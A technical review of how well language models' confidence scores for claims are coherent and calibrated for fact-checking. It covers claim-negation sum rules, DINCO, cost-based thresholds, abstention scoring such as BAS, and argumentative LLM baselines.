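| Sum wrong by more than 10 points | 72.1% | 72.7% | 71.1% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| Narrower claim scored lower | 58.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 66% | 66% | 62% |
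| Broader claim scored higher | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 74% | 79% | 82% |

These results are poor. If both scores were random numbers between 0 and 100, their sum would miss 100 by more than 5 points in 90% of pairs and by more than 10 points in 81%. Llama 3 did worse with direct scoring, missing by those margins in 96.5% and 94.2% of pairs.

The argument tree made little difference on average. With the tree, fewer of GPT-4o's sums were off by more than 5 points, but the share off by more than 15 points rose from 46% to 51%. With only 100 claims, each of these percentages has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The tree was also at a disadvantage because averaging five scores removed some of the random variation from the other two methods.

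Chain-of-thought may have changed so little because its prompt gave the model conflicting instructions. The prompt added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the direct version, which told the model to "only respond with your confidence score, no other text". The model may therefore often have written no reasoning.

### What ties do to the ordering rule

Freedman and Toni counted a tie as a failure, arguing that a broader claim always covers some extra possibility and so must have a higher probability. But the extra possibility can be very unlikely. If the correct probabilities were 40.0% and 40.2%, a model that wrote 40 for both would have rounded correctly and still failed. Ties are more likely because models often write round numbers and this prompt encouraged "moderate probabilities" when the model was unsure. Averaging five scores breaks some ties, but not when the model gives the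 same number every time.

Gemma's results suggest that ties mattered. With direct scoring, it scored the narrower claim lower in only 45.2% of pairs, whereas random scores without ties would do so in about 50%. Another possible reason for the low figure is that added detail made some claims sound more plausible. People made the same mistake in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, where participants read a description of a woman called Linda and thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Freedman and Toni do not report how many pairs tied, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

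Counting ties as passes can also mislead. Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after they had supplied the answer to the first. The second step is easier, so confidence in it should be at least as high. The model's own assessments of its answers broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all were close to 100%. When Matta and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between sampled answers, which varied much more, 31% of questions broke the rule. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is therefore best.

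GPT-4o wrote the claims, so it and GPT-4o mini may have done relatively well partly because the wording suited them. Models also did better with broader claims than with narrower ones, but this could be because GPT-4o's broader versions differed more from the originals. Vague terms such as "slightly higher" also make it harder to write an exact negation. These problems matter less for comparing the three methods, because all three scored the same claims.

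### Weighting several possible scores

A written score doesn't show how close the model came to writing a different number. For the two GPT models, Freedman and Toni also took the five most probable next tokens and averaged the numbers they stood for, weighting each by its probability. In their example, the model gives 95 a probability of 0.803, 90 a probability of 0.179, and three other numbers the small remainder:

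$$0.803\times95+0.179\times90+0.010\times98+0.007\times85+0.001\times80\approx94$$

The five probabilities add up to 1 here. If they added up to only 0.9, the result would be about a tenth too low, and dividing it by 0.9 would correct it.

| Model | Score | Narrower scored lower | Broader scored higher | Sum wrong by over 5 points | Over 10 points | Over 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Direct | 62.7% | 77.1% | 76.6% | 52.9% | 44.6% |
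| GPT-4o mini | Weighted | 71.2% | 82.5% | 72.9% | 54.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 66% | 74% | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Weighted | 76% | 83% | 75% | 58% | 52% |

Weighting improved the ordering results for both models, although in their discussion Freedman and Toni mention this only for GPT-4o. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since two claims that both get a written score of 95 might have weighted scores of 94.0 and 94.6.

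Weighting did not clearly reduce the larger errors on the sum rule. This makes sense, because the mean of five written scores already roughly estimates the weighted score. In the example, five replies might well be four 95s and one 90, which also average 94. Weighting estimates the model's average score more precisely, but it doesn't correct an average that is too high for both a claim and its negation.

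The method also needs replies that begin with a number. Freedman and Toni could not use it with the open models because they often wrote other text first.

### When a claim and its negation both pass

With a threshold of 50, a score of 60 for the Kepler claim and 55 for its negation would label both as true. Scores of 90 and 25 have the same sum but give opposite verdicts, as a claim and its negation should. For fact-checking, counting contradictory verdicts is therefore useful in addition to measuring how far the sum is from 100.

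In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that outputs probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 test items was a question about how one text related to another, for example whether a premise supported a hypothesis, contradicted it or left it open. For each of the three possible labels, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not.

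| Score | Average error in the sum | Sum wrong by over 10 points | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written probability | 12.2 points | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first-token probability | 29.3 points | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

Qwen's written scores rarely broke the sum rule by more than 10 points, but when they did, the errors were large. The scores were also very coarse, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that writes one of these values for a statement and the other for its negation satisfies the rule exactly. Qwen's first-token probabilities followed the rule much less closely. When asked whether a premise supported a hypothesis, Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11, and only 0.42 when the question was negated.

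The same model therefore tended to accept both statements when it wrote a probability and to reject both when Li and colleagues read its token probabilities. This makes it hard to say that the model has incoherent beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, notes that a language model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. It suggests measuring that strength by adding up the probabilities of all the replies that would express agreement with a statement. Until researchers settle on such a definition, scores that break the rule could mean either that the model's beliefs are inconsistent or that the scores measure them poorly. In both cases, a fact-checker that relies on the scores can give contradictory verdicts.

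A simple adjustment can make the scores of a claim and its negation add up to 100. If the claim scores 60 and its negation 55, subtracting half of the excess 15 points from each gives 52.5 and 47.5, so only the claim still scores above 50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tested this kind of adjustment on a model without training it further. Accuracy on claims paired with their negations rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. But when the adjustment forced two paraphrases of a claim to have the same score, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives every claim and every negation a score of 50 also obeys the sum rule.

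### The same rules in newer models

Newer models often do far better on the sum rule. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states in the 2020 election, treating the two candidates' wins in a state as opposites. On average, the sum of GPT-5's two probabilities differed from 100% by 0.004 percentage points, compared with 24.8 points for people who had answered the same questions.

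However, GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it always had its earlier answer when asked about the other candidate, and it may have subtracted that answer from 100. Later questions asked about combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. By then, the answers about single states were usually no longer available, and 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts, compared with 58.5% of people's judgements.

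*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoided this problem by asking every question in a separate conversation. It tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, no model had a median error above 2 points. Freedman and Toni's failure rates, which came from older models, are therefore a poor guide to current models, although Potash's prompts supplied evidence for each question and Freedman and Toni's did not.

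Potash's main test was harder. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of the sources may be careful or careless. The model gives the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it also gives the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of closure if the source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

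$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

The first product covers the case where the source is careful and the second the case where it is careless, so a coherent model's direct answer should match their sum. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models had noticeably larger gaps, especially when claims had several parts and the prompt described probabilities in words instead of numbers.

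The gap also lets researchers find unreliable scores without labels. In every model, direct answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. This is partly automatic, because two estimates that disagree cannot both be right. However, researchers can't tell from the gap which estimate to trust. When the gap was large, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

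### Asking the same question again

A model can also give conflicting answers to exactly the same question. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its team marked the replies to 22 questions by hand, covering simple facts as well as contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

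Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Answers can change from one day to the next because of random sampling, an update to the chatbot or different search results. A researcher who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is typical.

Taking a majority vote over several answers helps only if the model is usually right. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being correct, the majority of five is correct 84% of the time, but with a 30% chance this falls to 16%. Full Fact also found that some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Voting might not fix these errors, because a chatbot could give the same wrong answer every day.

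Averaging scores has the same limit. Suppose that the error in the sum of a claim's score and its negation's score is $\mu$ on average, and varies randomly around that value with variance $\sigma^2$. After averaging $K$ independent repeats, the expected squared error is

$$\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. If the claim's scores average 60 and the negation's average 55, their sum will stay close to 115 however many times a researcher asks.

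In practice, there may be little random variation to remove. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, forecast stock returns. They measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. Averaging up to five answers reduced this profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds. Li and colleagues found even less benefit for Jev, with averaging two answers to each question reducing the average error in the sum from 6.4 points to 6.3.

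Changing the prompt had more effect in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same request made the forecasts more coherent, and asking about all 14 related events at once removed almost all the incoherence. Irrelevant details made the forecasts less coherent, even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Repeating one prompt can't reveal this sensitivity, because every repeat contains the same details.

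Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap between their direct and combined estimates, equivalent to about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, and their gaps varied about equally with the wording. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over wordings should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to have the same sign across wordings of a question, so averaging would leave most of its incoherence. A fixed correction wouldn't work well either, because Gemini's direct estimate was too high on some questions and too low on others.

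## Saturated scores and the choice of threshold

Saturated scores bunch together near the top of the scale, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) addresses saturation with a method called DINCO. When a model gives high scores to several claims that can't all be true, DINCO uses the excess confidence to correct the scores.

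### How saturation limits the choice

Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of true claims accepted, and a false positive rate, the share of false claims accepted. Raising the threshold lowers both. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured both rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using P(True) for its own answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. So many scores were practically 1 that any threshold low enough to let through a reasonable share of the right answers also let through at least 24% of the wrong ones. Someone who could tolerate a false positive rate of only 5% would have had no usable threshold.

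Written scores bunch together as well. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer to exam questions, school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of its answers, so even a threshold of 100 would accept all of those answers, although only about 79% of them were right.

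All the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20. On a measure of this ability that adjusts for task difficulty, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 60 to 100 did not spread the scores out, because the models kept giving numbers near 100.

### Scoring the alternatives too

Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that models are suggestible, in that seeing a claim in the prompt raises a model's confidence in it when the model has little information about the subject. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. DINCO estimates this bias from the scores of rival claims and divides it out.

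1. The model scores the original claim.
2. It generates alternatives, called distractors. For a question, these are other probable answers. For a sentence, the prompt asks for a similar statement that is plausible but false.
3. The model scores each distractor in a separate request. If it saw them all together, it could make the scores add up to 1 by simple arithmetic.
4. A second, smaller model estimates which statements imply or contradict each other. A distractor counts for less if it repeats another distractor or is compatible with the original claim.
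5. The original score is divided by the weighted total.

With $s(c)$ for the score of a claim, $c_0$ for the original claim, and $u(c)$ and $d(c)$ for a distractor's uniqueness and its contradiction of the original, the corrected score is

$$s'(c_0)=\frac{s(c_0)}{\max\!\big(1,\; s(c_0)+\sum_{c} s(c)\,u(c)\,d(c)\big)}$$

Here is an invented example:

| Claim | Score | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Contribution to total |
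|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler was born in 1571 (original) | 0.90 | – | – | 0.90 |
| Kepler was born in 1564 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Kepler's year of birth was 1564 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Kepler was born in Germany | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.5, so the score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If the total is below 1, the score stays unchanged, because the distractors may not include the answer that the model would score highest. The full method then averages the corrected score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. If four of the five samples agreed here, the final score would be 0.70.

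The table compares DINCO with simpler scores. The TriviaQA columns are averages over four open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Score | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1: ECE | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.279 | 0.766 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.187 | 0.787 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.209 | 0.772 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
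| P(True) corrected by distractors | 0.160 | 0.824 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO (five distractors, five samples) | 0.110 | 0.849 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

DINCO had the lowest calibration error in both tests, though the probability of the written answer was slightly better at ranking GPT-4.1's answers. On TriviaQA, DINCO's average ECE was 0.077 lower than that of the best baseline, the probability of the written answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report a gap of 0.099 to the best baseline, but that is the gap to sample agreement, which had a higher average ECE than the probability of the written answer.

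DINCO also reduced saturation. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers, the two scores differed in 67% of pairs with P(True), 83% with agreement among 100 samples and 99.8% with DINCO. Without the second model's weights, however, correcting P(True) by distractors made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.240 to 0.358.

DINCO is much weaker without token probabilities, which are unavailable for many current models. When GPT-4.1 wrote its confidence as a number, DINCO's ECE was 0.161, better than sample agreement, but its AUROC was only 0.605.

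The experiment closest to checking supplied claims split model-written biographies into single statements. For Qwen3-8B, DINCO had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.433 for P(True) and 0.162 for sample agreement. It ranked the statements no better than sample agreement, with an AUROC of 0.767 compared with 0.771.

Common misconceptions are a problem for this method too. If a model gives a popular falsehood 0.95 and every alternative 0.02, the total is barely above 1, so the falsehood keeps its high score.

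### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that accepting a false claim costs $C_F$, rejecting a true one costs $C_T$, and a correct verdict costs nothing. If a claim is true with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pC_T$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_T}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad accepting a falsehood is relative to rejecting a truth. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad, as it might be for a medical leaflet, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

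The rule applies to probabilities, so using it directly on a model's scores assumes they are calibrated. Suppose only 40% of the claims a model scores at 0.8 are true. If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, it is better to reject these claims, even though their scores are above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right in general only if the scores are calibrated and the two mistakes are equally bad.

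With labelled claims, a researcher can instead fit the threshold by sorting the claims by score, trying a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring scores, and keeping the one whose mistakes give the lowest total loss. The researcher then has to measure accuracy on other claims, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it. Freedman and colleagues did not tune their threshold of 50 in this way. A comparison that fits a threshold for a structured method should also fit one for each baseline.

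The other approach is to correct the scores and then use the cost formula. One common correction, isotonic regression, finds the mapping from scores to probabilities that best fits the labels without ever giving a higher score a lower probability. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied it to the stated confidence of GPT-oss-120B on SimpleQA:

| Labelled answers used | ECE afterwards |
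|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| 10 | 23.9% |
| 25 | 13.7% |
| 50 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% |

Fifty labelled answers did almost as well as a thousand. Correcting the scores has the advantage that the same mapping works however false positives and false negatives are weighted. But the correction can't undo saturation, because all answers with a score of 95 get the same corrected probability.

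### When the share of true claims changes

Both approaches can fail if true claims are more or less common in use than in the labelled data. Suppose that half the labelled claims were true, and that 80% of those with some score were true. Now the model has to check rumours, only 20% of which are true. If true and false claims still get the same range of scores as before, Bayes' rule gives the new probability $p'$:

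$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the old share of true claims and $\pi'$ is the new one. The odds for these claims were 4 to 1. The second factor is 0.25/1, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and the claims are now 50% likely to be true. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold on the old probabilities has to rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

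Many test sets contain about as many true claims as false ones, but the claims people send to a fact-checker may not be so evenly split. AUROC doesn't reveal this mismatch because it doesn't depend on the proportion of claims that are true.

### Scores exactly at the threshold

A claim with a score of exactly 50 counts as false if the rule for true is "above 50" and as true if the rule is "at least 50". A model may write 50 often, since it is the obvious number to choose when unsure. Suppose it does so for 20 claims out of 100, and 5 of those 20 are true. Counting all 20 as false gets 15 right and counting them as true gets 5 right, so the choice of rule changes accuracy on the 100 claims by 10 percentage points.

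If a score of 50 meant a 50% chance, both rules would do equally well on average. A large difference between them therefore suggests that the model's scores of 50 are not calibrated.

In Dai and Wang's data, the scores bunch between 90 and 100, where a cautious user might put the threshold. GPT-5.2 gave 42.1% of its answers a score of 95, and those answers would pass a threshold of "at least 95" but not one of "above 95". A paper should state which rule it used and how many scores fell exactly on the threshold.

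### When a model can decline to answer

Abstention adds a third choice. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-k(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0 when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering improves the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above a threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point and 0.9 for a penalty of 9 points. With no penalty, guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

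Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models have no such penalty and so reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose putting a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Putting this penalty into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly $t$. (They pair a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

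They want the target in the prompt because language model creators would otherwise find it hard to agree on a threshold. If one model answers nearly everything and another answers only when it is almost certain, the penalty determines which scores better. With a stated target, a model can follow the same policy at every penalty, and researchers can test whether it does by varying the target. Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, similarly deducted marks for wrong answers.

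For a true-or-false claim, the option to abstain creates two thresholds. Under the same scoring, answering "true" has a higher expected score than abstaining if $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$, and answering "false" does if $p$ is below $1/(1+k)$. With $k=3$, claims above 0.75 count as true, claims below 0.25 count as false and the rest are uncertain. If $k$ is 1 or less, there is no middle zone, because one of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

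The thresholds need not be symmetrical. If an "uncertain" verdict costs $U$, for example because a person then has to check the claim, the rule is

$$\text{true if } p>1-\frac{U}{C_F},\qquad \text{false if } p<\frac{U}{C_T}$$

with "uncertain" in between, as long as the first threshold is higher than the second. Take the medical leaflet, where accepting a falsehood costs 9 and rejecting a truth costs 1, and suppose that a check costs 0.5. Claims above 0.944 then count as true and claims below 0.5 count as false. One trained system described later also returns "uncertain" as a verdict.

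Abstaining usually raises accuracy on the remaining claims, since the model skips the ones it is most likely to get wrong. A method that can abstain therefore has an unfair advantage over a baseline that has to answer everything. This advantage disappears if the baseline can skip the same share of claims, starting with those where it is least confident.

### BAS, a score for every penalty at once

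Accuracy at one threshold shows how useful a model's confidence is for one set of costs. Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, to cover all of them. They imagine a user who accepts an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and who scores it with Kalai and colleagues' penalty. They then average the points over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. An answer counts only for targets up to $s$, so a right answer earns

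$$\int_0^s 1\,dt=s$$

and a wrong one earns

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s)$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.90. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $s$, its expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. This is highest at $s=p$, so a model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. Stating zero confidence in every answer gives a BAS of 0.

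Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (0.39 to 0.76), and a negative BAS on SimpleQA (from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini). Across this range of penalties, users would have done better to ignore the SimpleQA answers than to rely on the models' stated confidence.

BAS can reveal differences between models that ECE does not. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama 3.3 had a BAS of −2.97 and Mistral Medium had −1.26, because Llama 3.3 assigned near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers.

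The two remedies they tried on SimpleQA both raised BAS considerably:

| Model | One answer, one number | Three guesses with probabilities | Corrected with labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 |

Asking for three guesses hardly changed the models' accuracy or how well they ranked their answers. This supports the earlier suspicion that asking for several guesses works mainly by lowering confidence in the top one. Correcting the scores with labelled answers brought every model close to 0, the result for a model that is never confident. The corrected scores were calibrated but still of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

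Under BAS, a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which makes the penalty −8.21. A 99% cap would make it −3.62. The choice of cap is arbitrary, but it could largely determine the result for models that write 100 as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro does. BAS also gives equal weight to every target between 0 and 1. A fact-checker who knows the costs of mistakes can instead measure the average cost at the threshold those costs imply.

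### Whether models act on their own confidence

In all these calculations, a person or a program compares the score with a threshold. When the model itself decides whether to abstain, its confidence might not affect the decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they had rewritten as four-option multiple choice.

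GPT-4o first had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. The researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities calibrated on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt had not mentioned a threshold. The chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 points for every 10 points of added confidence.

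To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, while it answered questions. They took the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer and its activity on questions where abstaining was a close alternative, then added or subtracted that difference. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

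This shows that the model's internal state controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers chose the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so adding the difference may have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence in the answers.

Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious to follow the threshold accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

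In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a more negative result when they stated a penalty instead. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

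The researchers then applied the $k/(1+k)$ rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. They divided scores by $1+k$ to make different penalties comparable. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, applying the rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for never answering. Even the correct rule did not work well because the models' stated confidence was too high.

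The two experiments are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues showed that models tend to abstain on the questions where they are less confident, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed that models don't adjust how often they abstain to fit a penalty. The prompts also differed, since Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and told them to play safe, whereas the prompts that stated penalties also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. Collecting the scores and applying the threshold outside the model is safer for a fact-checker.

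Training can make models follow a stated target more closely. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained Qwen models with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, and explained why an earlier attempt had failed. The usual training method samples several replies to a question, subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right. With a target of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a target of 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. He, He and colleagues left out the division and, to keep training stable, scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on.

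As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on more questions, up from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, but 81% is still short of 90%. The shortfall was concentrated in factual recall. Averaged over all the targets, accuracy fell short by 38 percentage points on SimpleQA and not at all on school mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter version did little better on SimpleQA, falling short by 37 points.

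He and colleagues also compared letting the model decide with training it to state its confidence and applying the target from outside. On an average score across eight tests that counted both right answers and mistakes, applying the target from outside did better for the small model (0.173 against 0.153), while letting the model decide did better for the large one (0.188 against 0.146). The model that stated its confidence did so only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 could not change any of its decisions.

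## Argumentative LLMs against three baselines

Freedman and colleagues compared direct questions, stated confidence and chain-of-thought with a method they call argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, on the same claims. An ArgLLM writes arguments for and against a claim, scores them, and calculates a verdict from the scores. The experiment dates from 2024, so its models are obsolete. Its design is still useful because some versions of ArgLLMs start from the same number that the confidence baseline uses, so comparing them with that baseline shows how much the arguments add.

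### The three baseline prompts

The direct question tells the model to act as an analyst and determine whether a statement is "correct, accurate and truthful". The prompt ends with "Result:", and the model fills in "True" or "False".

The confidence prompt instructs the model to give a well-calibrated estimate from 0% to 100% and, if it is unsure, to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities". Scores above 50% count as "true", and the same untuned rule applies to the argument trees. Requesting moderate scores may help calibration, but it moves the scores of uncertain claims towards the cut-off, where a small change can reverse the verdict.

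Chain-of-thought takes two calls. In the first, the model is given the claim and reasons "step by step" in up to 768 tokens. The second call is a new conversation containing that reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the final answer (true or false) is:". As printed in the paper, the second prompt does not repeat the claim, so the model has to infer the claim from the reasoning.

The models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to every method. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.4, this temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.64 and 0.36, so the model still answers "False" in more than a third of replies.

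### The claims and models

The three datasets contain 500 claims each, 250 true and 250 false, so a model that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

- TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA and tests common misconceptions.
- StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions need reasoning steps that the question doesn't spell out. To decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, a model has to compare when he lived with when laptops existed.
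- MedClaim comes from medical board exam questions. Each claim follows background information that the model has to accept as true.

Freedman and colleagues rewrote the original questions and answers as claims because the models did poorly at judging question-answer pairs. They tested five open models (Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini). They also tested the larger GPT-4o, but only on MedClaim. To save computation, they ran the open models with each weight compressed to 4 bits.

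### From arguments to a score

The simplest argument tree takes four steps:

1. The model writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. It can reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. The model scores each argument from 0 to 100, considering both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or attacks the claim. This prompt also invites moderate scores.
3. The claim gets a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim.
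4. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the three numbers.

Rago, Toni and colleagues published DF-QuAD in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016), before chatbots like these existed, to help people weigh the arguments in a debate. If $v_0$ is the starting score, $s$ the strength of the support and $a$ the strength of the attack, the final score is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0+(1-v_0)(s-a) & \text{if } s\ge a\\ v_0-v_0(a-s) & \text{if } s<a\end{cases}$$

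The score moves part of the way towards 1 if the support is stronger, or towards 0 if the attack is stronger. Only the difference in strength counts, so opposing arguments of equal strength cancel out whether they are excellent or weak.

In the Kepler example, the supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a neutral start, the result is

$$0.5+(1-0.5)\times(0.85-0.70)=0.575$$

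The paper's figure gives 0.75 instead. The same arguments would produce that number only if the starting score were about 0.71, because 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 is roughly 0.75. With that starting score, the confidence baseline would already have labelled the claim true. The figure contrasts the tree's "true" with the "false" from the direct question and chain-of-thought, but in that case the arguments would not have caused the difference.

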